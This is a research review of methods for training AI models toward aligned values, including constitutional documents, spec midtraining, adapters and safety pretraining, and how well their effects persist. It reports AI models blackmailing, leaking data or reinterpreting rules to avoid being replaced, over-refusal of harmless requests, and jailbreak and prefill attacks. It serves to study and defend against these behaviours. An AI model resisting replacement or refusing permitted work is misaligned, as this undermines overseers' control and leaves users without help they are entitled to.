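The strongest support is the fall from 15% to about 3% when every response in both datasets rejected the unethical option. But the added instruction also told the model to be transparent, object openly and defer to people, which can change what it does beyond rejecting that option, as well as how it explains itself. For example, a response that refuses sabotage and reports the pressure to commit it shows better conduct than one that refuses without reporting the pressure.

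One variant also worked for a reason other than better explanations. Kutasov and colleagues took well-behaved responses, added an instruction before them to "stop at nothing" in pursuit of a goal, and trained on the result. This instruction normally makes misbehaviour more common, but training on good responses to it reduced the misalignment rate further. Good behaviour under that pressure differs more from what the model would otherwise do, so each example corrects more. The same could be true of responses that reason carefully about values.

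A cleaner test would be to delete the explanations from the best dataset but keep every action. Wang and colleagues did something similar with STAR-1 and found that the effect depended on the kind of model, and the same could be true for Claude.

Anthropic ran all of these experiments and wrote the constitution, the training data and most of the tests. Claude models generated the data and often graded the results, so both steps could miss the same problems. Anthropic partly addressed this by running a version of its audit on Opus 4.5 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the graders, and Opus 4.5 still scored well against its competitors. Most of the training experiments used Sonnet- and Haiku-class models, and the researchers say they lack systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

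The experiments also don't show how much adding advice data would help. Kutasov and colleagues give results for only one size of the advice dataset, and the misalignment rate on the honeypots is about 1%, which leaves little room to measure an improvement. Training on 300,000, 3 million and 30 million tokens of rewritten advice, then comparing audit scores, would separate the effect of quantity from that of quality.

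## Synthetic documents about a model's constitution

Anthropic's advice conversations trained Claude on examples of good replies. Synthetic document training instead uses AI-written text such as articles, stories and podcast transcripts, with no reply for the model to imitate. A developer can train a model on these documents before training it to be an assistant. This can change how the model predicts AI systems will behave before it is trained on any safety conversations.

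### Implanting beliefs with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied the method with false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A model used this description to propose kinds of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then drafted and revised the documents. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, each with a marker at the start, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the markers and web pages, the model was too likely to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

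The trained models generally acted on the claims in tasks that involved the claims only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also stuck to most claims when another model disputed them over four turns. Models given a claim only in their instructions often gave it up.

Claims that contradict basic science were less secure. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text. Training on many different documents generalised better than training on paraphrases of the original description.

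A claim about Claude's character contradicts much less of a model's existing knowledge than a claim about gravity does, so it should be easier to implant. But a model could believe that Claude is honest without being honest itself. Kutasov and colleagues think the connection lies in the expectations about AI characters that Claude 4 fell back on in the honeypots, which it probably learned from science fiction. In simplified form:

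P(blackmail) = Σ P(c) · P(blackmail | c)

Here c is a kind of AI character, and the sum runs over all the characters the model might play. Suppose the model plays a ruthless character with probability 0.5 and a principled one otherwise. The ruthless character blackmails 80% of the time and the principled one never does, so the blackmail rate is 40%. If training on stories about principled AIs reduces the ruthless character's probability to 0.2, the rate falls to 16%, even if no story mentions blackmail.

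### Documents and stories about Claude

Kutasov and colleagues first tested stories alone. They had a pretrained model write 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, then trained a base model on the stories and afterwards on generic chat data. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less on the honeypots than a model trained only on the chat data, although the stories didn't target blackmail or the other behaviours tested.

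The researchers then built a larger collection of documents about the constitution itself. Claude listed about a hundred types of document and split each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. It then wrote several documents for each subtype. A new instance of Claude reviewed every draft and rewrote it where necessary, and a final step removed documents that didn't fit the constitution well.

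The instructions ruled out invented facts about the wider world, such as experts who don't exist, because the model might learn those too. They called for some critical and neutral documents as well as positive ones. But any quote from Claude had to fit the constitution, so that the model would not learn from examples of Claude misbehaving.

The most effective documents resembled ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might write about their country's constitution. To test whether the format mattered, the researchers had Claude convert the documents into chats, each with a user's question and a lightly rephrased version of the document as the reply. For every style of document, models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values,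 which test behaviour more than knowledge.

One possible reason for the difference is that a chat example shows only that the assistant says certain things about itself. The model could learn from such examples that the assistant tends to make things up about itself, whereas the model has already learned many true facts from documents. Kutasov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and say they don't fully understand the difference.

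Adding fictional stories to the documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers used about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which AI characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. The stories described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have done as well.

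Training on a large collection of documents that emphasised positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens. This is some of the best evidence that volume itself can help, because the documents contain nothing much like the blackmail test. However, the smaller collections were not random samples of the larger ones, so their content also differed slightly.

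A blackmail rate of 19% is still high. Training on 3 million tokens of advice had reduced misalignment to about 1%, but that experiment started with the finished Claude Sonnet 4, while the models here had only generic chat training after the documents. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't show which kind of text is more efficient.

### What Claude believes and what "you" believe

A model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. They take this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed the content. However, the models with better recall had often trained on more text, so the extra training could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

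The researchers also asked the same questions in two forms, one about what Claude thinks and one about what "you" think. The answers differed, even when the later chat data included high-quality replies in line with the constitution, and even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers infer that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. The document instructions may have contributed to this. They required a third party's perspective except in quotations and sample conversations, and a model could learn a lot about Claude from such text without learning that it is Claude.

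A Google DeepMind team found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour when it trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about Gemini's supposed traits. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. In the final versions, training on sample conversations improved results on all four of the team's alignment tests, and training on documents improved results on most of them. The team went weeks without a positive result, and document training often damaged the model's other abilities. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant seemed to help.

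The team also found that more data can do harm. It had generated conversations in which the model asked for clarification of a vague request. Each was reasonable on its own, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

### Whether the effect survives later training

To test persistence, Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a Haiku-class model and then put each through reinforcement learning. The first had only generic fine-tuning, and the second trained on constitutional documents before the same fine-tuning. The other two trained on the documents and then on better conversations, about either harmlessness or Claude's values.

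The versions trained on documents kept their advantage throughout, on the honeypots, the questions about the constitution and a lightweight automated audit. Reinforcement learning improved alignment further, but its environments targeted harmlessness, so it rewarded much the same behaviour that the documents described. The researchers do not claim that documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

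In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result from a harder test. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs behave well, a second on scenarios in which AIs behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training on maths, coding and similar tasks, but no safety training.

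On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. But on most of the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy without documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment in either form may make the subject more prominent to the model. The exception was blackmail, where documents about good AIs helped more. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

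OpenAI used about as many tokens as Anthropic, so volume probably doesn't explain the different outcomes. OpenAI's scenarios were about fictional AIs in general, while most of Anthropic's text described the constitution of the model in training. Unlike OpenAI's, Anthropic's later training also reinforced good behaviour. Either difference could explain the outcomes, and neither company tested them separately.

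Even unrelated training can remove the effect in a small model. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant on about 2,500 documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a copy trained on questions and answers. After 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training, the two models scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The documents also supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, so the initial lead can't be attributed to their format alone.

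### Model spec midtraining

It is often unclear from a conversation why an assistant behaved as it did. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning in which the model trains on varied synthetic documents about its spec. These documents explain the behaviour shown later in the fine-tuning conversations.

They illustrate this with fine-tuning conversations in which an assistant states cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might choose this way because they value affordability, favour American products, or just like cream cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the choices by affordability and another by pro-American values. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

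The first copy then preferred cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations, so the conversations seem to have activated the value that the documents described.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of why this works:

P(value | examples) ∝ P(examples | value) · P(value)

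If affordability and patriotism predict the cheese choices equally well, the examples can't favour either. If the documents make affordability nine times as probable as patriotism before fine-tuning, it will still be nine times as probable after 100 or 100,000 cheese conversations. Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the rule shows how a dataset can grow without settling what the model should learn from it. It also suggests that a few examples that fit only one value could outweigh the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a 2% share of conflicting examples was enough to do so.

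Li and colleagues then tested the method on a safety problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and it can try to prevent this by leaking company data or endangering an employee. The spec explains why fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consists of single-turn conversations without tools.

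The researchers compared their method with the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, which trains on similar conversations with written reasoning but no documents. These are the average misalignment rates:

| Model | Original | Deliberative baseline | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on documents and then on conversations without reasoning also did better than the baseline on both models. This could be useful to developers who don't want to train the chain of thought directly because they fear it would become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

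As with Anthropic's advice data, the tests differed from the training more in format than in subject, because the spec dealt with self-preservation. The Qwen models were already assistants when the document training began, because the researchers wanted to see whether the method could improve finished models. These results therefore don't show that the documents have to come before a model learns to be an assistant.

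### How much fine-tuning data the documents replaced

Li and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, with the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents matched the others with far fewer conversations:

| Model and conversations | Reduction in conversations needed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | about 40 times |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | about 60 times |
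| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | about 10 times |

At the rate for Qwen2.5-32B, 2,000 conversations after document training would work as well as 80,000 without it. The developer would need far fewer conversations but may not need less text overall. If a conversation averages 500 tokens, the 78,000 conversations saved come to 39 million tokens, about as many as the documents contain. In that case, the documents may be the better choice only if they cost less to write or do something the conversations can't.

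On Qwen3-32B, the documents' advantage also disappeared with the largest fine-tuning datasets. With enough conversations that included reasoning, the model without documents reached nearly the same misalignment rate as the model with them, and both were close to zero. On this test, the documents only reduced the number of conversations needed to reach that rate. More fine-tuning data had therefore improved behaviour in agentic situations unlike those conversations, so it did more than extend coverage to similar requests.

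A harder test might still show a difference between the two models, since neither had much room left to improve on this one. The scaling results also come from one training run per setting, while the main comparison used four. The experiment kept the amount of document text fixed, so it measures how the value of documents changes with more conversations, not with more documents.

### Specs with reasons and specs with more rules

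Anthropic's constitution mostly explains reasons, on the theory that a model can apply a rule in new situations if it understands the rule. A developer could instead write more rules to cover more situations. To compare these approaches, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third split them into many subrules. The two expanded specs were the same length, and the training data for all three had the same number of tokens.

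Both additions reduced misalignment. The researchers also counted cases of "policy misuse", where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. For example, a model might treat a rule about preventing harm as a reason to stop its own replacement.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
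| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

This supports Anthropic's theory on one kind of error, with a fairer comparison than Anthropic's own experiments. But adding rules also helped, so the benefit isn't unique to adding reasons. Both additions may have helped partly by making the documents more varied, since the amount of training text was equal and the documents about the shortest spec had to cover the same five rules many more times.

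### Constitutional adapters

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested whether this kind of text could also protect models against jailbreaks. They had first trained on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but the resulting defences worked poorly against new attacks. They then had Claude Opus 5 generate about 18,000 documents, or 45 million tokens, from Claude's constitution. About nine tenths were stories, and the rest were conversations in the style of Anthropic's advice data. None contained a harmful request or a jailbreak.

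The researchers did not retrain the whole model. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes the model's output while its original parameters stay fixed. They also trained a control adapter on stories and advice from a handbook about careful work, which covers subjects such as fixing mistakes but leaves out ethics. Subtracting the control should remove the effects of the synthetic writing style and keep the effects of the constitution:

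W′ = W + α(C − K)

W is one of the model's original weight matrices, and C and K are the changes that the constitution adapter and the control adapter make to it. The number α sets the strength, so a company could raise it for a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks.

The researchers trained the adapters on the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, then attached them to the finished assistant. They tested the result against PAIR and two multi-turn attacks. Crescendo starts with an innocent topic and gradually escalates, while ActorAttack approaches the harmful goal through related people and subjects. These are attack success rates, with the adapters' results averaged over three training runs:

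| Attack | No defence | Safety instruction | Constitution adapter | Control subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 44% | 26% | 19% | 3% |
| ActorAttack | 95% | 90% | 77% | 59% |
| Crescendo | 99% | 96% | 89% | 75% |

The adapters were trained on stories and advice, so the improved resistance to jailbreaks is good evidence that the training generalised beyond its data. They also remained effective when tens of thousands of tokens from a 1908 book about horses came before an attack, whereas a safety instruction at the start of the same prompt eventually became worse than no instruction. In a separate test with the model acting as an email agent, the adapters almost eliminated leaks of embarrassing information.

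However, over-refusal rose by 10 to 18 percentage points. Some of the protection could come from refusing more of everything, but probably not all of it. Another defence, which pushes the model's internal activity towards refusal, raised over-refusal by a similar amount but lowered the success of the two multi-turn attacks by only 7 to 8 points. Crescendo still succeeded three quarters of the time against the better adapter. The models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test attackers who can inspect or alter the adapter. They also attached it after the rest of Qwen's training had finished, so no later training could have weakened it.

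## Synthetic safety text in pretraining

The document collections described so far held at most a few hundred million tokens, and models usually trained on them late in pretraining or after it. Researchers have also put synthetic safety text into the main pretraining stage, where it can run to billions of tokens. They argue mainly that this could make safe behavior more persistent. A model learns during pretraining how people break into wifi networks, and later safety training may only discourage it from telling anyone. If it had first learned about the subject in a safe form, further training might do less damage to its safety.

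### Rewriting harmful web pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the same web text. GPT-4o-mini first scored a sample of pages for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5. Two smaller models scored the rest, and the researchers used the higher of the two scores because they preferred false alarms to missed harm.

Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context and explaining the risks. The twelve rewriting prompts covered formats from podcasts to classroom lectures. A page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. The rewriting produced over 100 billion tokens.

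The recipe had three other parts. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker declines and explains why. Llama then turned such dialogues into "moral education" articles, so that the lessons also appeared outside conversations. Finally, the researchers inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text. When the finished model writes, a search method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly drops the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

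Before any fine-tuning, the standard model gave harmful completions to 44% of test prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model. All the models then had the same kind of instruction training, about a tenth of it refusals, which brought their rates close to zero. The differences reappeared after one round of fine-tuning on school maths problems. Maini and colleagues measured the separate ingredients only at this point:

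| Pretraining data | Harmful-response rate after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unchanged web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages that scored 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Same, plus tags and SafeBeam | about 8% |

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the model less safe, perhaps because it had not learned to recognise harm. Adding the rewritten pages then lowered the rate by 10.2 points, but this left it only 5.2 points below the rate for unchanged web text. Adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5 points, and adding moral education by a further 5.1. Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but their figures show that it brought the smallest of the three. The order of the additions may also have affected the size of each gain, since they never tested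 refusals or moral education without the rewritten pages.

This is good evidence that the effect of safety pretraining persists, because the models had looked about equally safe before the maths training. The safety-pretrained models also did as well as the standard one on general benchmarks, averaging 42.9% without the tags, compared with 42.8% for the standard model.

Synthetic safety text in pretraining did not give the model's safety token depth. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer to the released model, SafeLM. It complied with the request 60.9% of the time, compared with 64.2% for an ordinary safety-trained model of the same size. The two models differed in other ways, including six times as much pretraining text for SafeLM, but a large advantage in token depth should still have been visible. SafeLM also refused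 some harmless requests, such as one for a Japan travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate.

### Stories and articles about AI behaviour

Where Maini and colleagues changed the pretraining text about harm, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the text about AI. Like Anthropic, they suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from text about badly behaved AIs.

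Their test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the designing AI's own goals. For each of 2,671 questions, other models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in such a situation behaves well and about as many in which it behaves badly. The documents included research papers, news articles, film plots and similar texts.

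The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Synthetic documents made up about 1% of each stage, or 5.5 billion tokens in all. Other versions received only 0.5 billion tokens, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. All then had the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and DPO and included ordinary safety examples. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the questions that had matching documents, with prompts that told the model it was an AI:

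| Synthetic documents | Tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| None, and most web text about AI removed | 0 | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| AI behaves badly, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| AI behaves badly, extra stage only | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| AI behaves well, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| AI behaves well, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% |
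| AI behaves well, extra stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect that mostly survived post-training. Including documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining also made the model safer after post-training than the model with no synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. However, adding the same documents only at the end of pretraining gave worse results.

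Post-training made all three models trained on good examples slightly or considerably worse. The researchers blame a mismatch between the post-training safety data, which covered users' harmful requests, and their own documents, which were about AIs seeking power or deceiving people.

The models also did well on the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks and had no matching documents. Misaligned choices there fell from 39.6% to 5.9% before post-training, and the gap remained afterwards (38.8% against 9.6%). So the models had not just memorised answers, but the generalisation is modest because the questions covered the same kinds of risk in the same two-choice format. Two ordinary open models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, made misaligned choices on 13% and 14% of the first set of questions, so better training of the usual kind may achieve as much on this test.

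General ability fell somewhat. The average over seven benchmarks was 49% without synthetic documents, 45% with good examples throughout and 47% when those examples came late. The largest drops, 11 points each, were on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the difference could be chance.

To test persistence, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the models' misalignment rates barely changed. But when they fine-tuned on subtly dangerous advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, all the models showed emergent misalignment, regardless of their pretraining. They also did no reasoning training, and OpenAI found that little of a similar effect remained after such training.

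### Harmful answers inferred from safe text

Li and colleagues object to both filtering and rewriting, because a model can work out harmful answers from text that is entirely safe. To test this they built MedSafetyWorld, an artificial medical world with 10,000 invented compounds and 1,500 invented outcomes, some of them dangerous. Its text can state a link in either direction:

- from a compound to its effect, as in "drug B leads to heart failure"
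- from an effect to its cause, as in "heart failure can be caused by drug B".

The researchers count only the second direction, from outcome to drug, as harmful, and only when the outcome is dangerous. A patient may need to know what a drug does, but someone who asks which drug causes heart failure may want to hurt somebody.

They pretrained a model with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens in each of five settings, then trained it to refuse the harmful questions. The baseline kept all the text. This table gives attack success rates for the four alternatives, first when the attacker supplies the start of the reply and then after harmless fine-tuning:

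| Treatment of the pretraining text | Supplied opening | Harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite harmful statements with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every mention of a dangerous outcome | near 0% | near 0% |
| Remove harmful statements, add safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

In the first alternative, the training data contained the statement that drug B leads to heart failure, but not that heart failure can be caused by drug B. The model could still infer the second statement from the first because the data contained many harmless links in both directions. Removing every mention of dangerous outcomes prevented the inference, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

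The argument is sound, but the "safe data" still contained the dangerous fact, in a form that the researchers had defined as safe. Real corpora have the same problem, since a leaflet about side effects also lists ways to cause them.

The poor result for rewriting doesn't contradict Maini and colleagues, because the two studies define failure differently. In MedSafetyWorld, an attack succeeds if the model names the right compound, so any text that preserves the link makes the model look less safe. Maini and colleagues wanted their model to keep its knowledge but decline to misuse it.

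### Regular safety reflection

Li and colleagues train the model to check its own text as it writes. They split each pretraining document into segments of up to 100 words, use a small classifier to label each segment safe or unsafe, and insert the label directly after the segment. An unsafe label also names the type of harm, and an end-of-text marker follows it, so the model learns to stop there. SafeLM's tags, by contrast, appear at random points and may come before the harmful passage.

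The researchers tested this on real text by pretraining models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They added the labels in pretraining, in post-training, in both or in neither, then supplied the start of a harmful answer:

| | No labels in post-training | Labels in post-training |
|---|---|---|
| No labels in pretraining | 64.2% | 17.7% |
| Labels in pretraining | 65.5% | 7.5% |

Labels in pretraining had no effect alone, and most of the improvement came from post-training. But when post-training also used the labels, having them in pretraining cut the remaining failures by more than half. The model showed real token depth in one successful case. The attacker supplied the opening of a guide to breaking into a car, and the model wrote a short, garbled passage, labelled it as unsafe and stopped.

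How well safety behavior survives fine-tuning depends on who controls the model. If a company mixes about 30 of its own examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and makes every reply start with a safety check, the harmful-response rate is 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without those two measures, which nobody can enforce on a downloaded model, the rates are 20.8% and 79.5%.

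### Early or late in pretraining

In the Tice study, adding 0.5 billion tokens of synthetic safety text at the very end worked almost as well as adding 5.5 billion throughout. Two other experiments suggest that the best time to add such text depends on the behaviour a developer wants.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, reused the *Safety Pretraining* data. They introduced the rewritten text and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20%, after 60%, or never, and trained on safe pages until then. Starting at 20% or 60% usually produced the safest models with ordinary sampling, but starting immediately was best with SafeBeam, which relies on the tags. Starting later leaves less of pretraining for the safety text, so more safety text did not consistently make models safer.

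*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) kept the amount of synthetic text fixed and varied when it was introduced. A model wrote short first-person comments on about a tenth of the web pages, judging each page by a constitution. The comments added 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the total. One model was then trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in the final stage.

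The first model followed the constitution better and less often chose the risky option in moral dilemmas unlike its training data. It led on the dilemmas by about 4 points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and by 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. But using comments only in the final stage protected at least as well against jailbreaks.

This result may differ from that of Tice and colleagues because their documents described situations much like the test questions, whereas the comments did not describe the dilemmas. Adding text late may be enough to cover more situations, but generalising to situations unlike those in the text may benefit from adding it early. This is only a guess from two studies that also differ in many other ways.

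### Token counts and effects

| Study | Model size | Synthetic text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | over 100 billion tokens | harmful responses after maths fine-tuning: 38.8% to 20.0% |
| Tice and colleagues, throughout | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion tokens | misaligned choices after post-training: 41.0% to 12.4% |
| Tice and colleagues, extra stage | 6.9 billion | 0.5 billion tokens | same measure: 41.0% to 14.4% |
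| Minder and colleagues | 3 billion | 2.7 billion tokens | risky choices: 19 points lower than with the same text added late |

The results in this table differ in too many ways to show whether half a billion tokens can do more than 100 billion. Rewritten web pages and articles about AI teach different things, so the tests differ too. Model size and timing also vary. Timing alone can matter a great deal. Tice and colleagues' model made misaligned choices 20.2% of the time when 0.5 billion tokens were added in midtraining, and 14.4% of the time when the same tokens were added after it.

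The type of text can matter more than the amount, even within one study. Tice and colleagues also tried 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The rewritten fiction was much less effective than their smaller set of targeted documents.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the amount of safety data. They varied how often the safety labels appeared in training a 360-million-parameter model. Attacks that supplied the start of a reply succeeded 21% of the time with a label every 100 words, 27% with one every 200, 39% with one every 300 and 33% with one every 1,000. More frequent labels generally made attacks less successful, but they also meant the model wrote less before checking its output, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the amount of data.

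## A test of whether midtrained values survive conflicting data

After training a model on documents about good values, a developer will train it on a great deal of other data, some of which may contradict the documents. For example, a faulty grader might reward a few dishonest answers. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026, Baines and colleagues measured how much contradiction midtrained values can withstand. They used up to 1 billion tokens of document text and models of up to about 110 billion parameters, so their experiments also provide unusually good evidence on the effects of using more synthetic text.

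### Assigning crews by charter or by profit

The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews. A clerk can follow either the profit rule, which picks the crew with the lowest total quote, or the charter, which has seven clauses and never mentions cost. Under three of the clauses, a crew qualifies only if it has enough skill for the run, fewer than three runs that week, and any specialty the run requires. Under the other four, the run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, with ties broken by the longest wait since the last run, then the most deferrals that quarter, then the lowest registry rank.

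In one training example, a run of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has a skill rating of 5 and would charge 405 coins. The next cheapest crew, Uvara, has a rating of only 2 and would charge 510 coins. The clerk would choose Kest under either rule, so the example doesn't show which rule the clerk followed. If Kest charged 630 coins, the clerk would choose Uvara under the profit rule but still choose Kest under the charter.

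The first of three training stages gave a base model synthetic documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. The synthetic documents, such as memos, incident reports and blog posts from this world, described clerks who follow the charter or clerks who maximise profit. A control model got only the ordinary text. All the models then had the same instruction training, followed by fine-tuning on 8,192 crew assignments. Most replies in the fine-tuning data named the crew without giving a reason. The test used new assignments in which the two rules conflict.

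### Replacing 164 examples

When all the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined which rule a model followed. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model in the study, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on charter documents and 5% after training on profit documents. The control model followed it 37% of the time. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' earlier finding on cheese preferences.

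The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the clerk picks the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The control model's rate fell to 5%, so the advantage from training on the documents shrank from 53 points to 8.

In the opposite test, 164 charter-following examples cut the profit-trained model's profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. The paper also calls this a reversal, but the model still chose profit slightly more often than it followed the charter (38%).

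The figure of 2% makes the main result look more surprising than it is. The other 98% of the examples fit both rules equally well, so every example that favoured one rule over the other favoured profit. As with the cheese conversations, Bayes' rule suggests that a few such examples could outweigh the documents. If the charter starts out nine times as probable as the profit rule and each conflicting example halves those odds, then after four examples they are

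9 × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 0.56

so profit is already the better explanation, with 160 examples still to come.

A more balanced mixture avoids this problem. Of its examples, 80% were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, so overall it favoured neither rule. Training on it still removed most of the benefit of midtraining, which is better evidence that the documents' influence was fragile.

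The conflicting examples also made the model's choices depend on price. The charter-trained model kept choosing the charter's crew after ambiguous fine-tuning, even as that crew became more expensive. After training with the 164 profit-seeking examples, it chose that crew much less often as the price difference grew.

### How many tokens overrode the documents?

The paper contrasts the 190 million tokens of midtraining documents with a tiny amount of conflicting text, but gives that text's length variously as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. Each conflicting example has between 300 and 1,200 tokens, so the 164 examples must total at least 49,200, which rules out 45,000 if that figure counts whole examples. The 80,000 figure fits one pass through the examples, at about 490 tokens each, and the 180,000 figure fits the two passes that the model made, at about 550 tokens each.

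The 190 million tokens also include repetition, since the model made four passes through about 47.5 million tokens of documents. The ratio of document text to conflicting text is therefore

190 million / 180,000 ≈ 1,060

counting every pass, or about 590 counting each text once. Dividing 190 million by 45,000 would give about 4,200, which is too high.

Even the corrected ratio is a poor measure of the relative strength of the two kinds of data. Fine-tuning applied the loss only to the replies, about 2% of each example, so the model learned to predict just around 3,600 tokens of conflicting text over two passes. But that text came last in training and had the same format as the test.

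### A model that still endorses the charter

The fine-tuned model's conversations showed little sign of the change. The researchers quizzed it on all seven clauses, asked how it would choose a crew, and posed everyday dilemmas between following a rule and making a profit. In one dilemma, a fairness policy says one supplier should get the next order, but another is cheaper. The model trained with the 164 profit-seeking examples answered almost exactly like the one trained only on ambiguous examples. It knew the charter equally well and was about as likely to say it preferred following rules to making a profit.

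A developer who tested values only by asking a model about them would therefore have missed the problem. Anthropic had found that models that recalled its constitution better also tended to behave better, but in this test knowledge and stated values stayed the same while behaviour changed completely.

### More documents or different examples

The researchers varied the volume of documents as well as the mix of fine-tuning examples. This table gives the share of assignments in which GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter when the rules disagreed. The document totals count all four passes:

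| Midtraining documents | 2% profit examples | Ambiguous only | 2% charter examples | All charter examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, 190 million tokens | 0% | 5% | 38% | 92% |
| None (control) | 5% | 37% | 77% | 98% |
| Charter, 20 million tokens | 15% | 84% | 94% | not tested |
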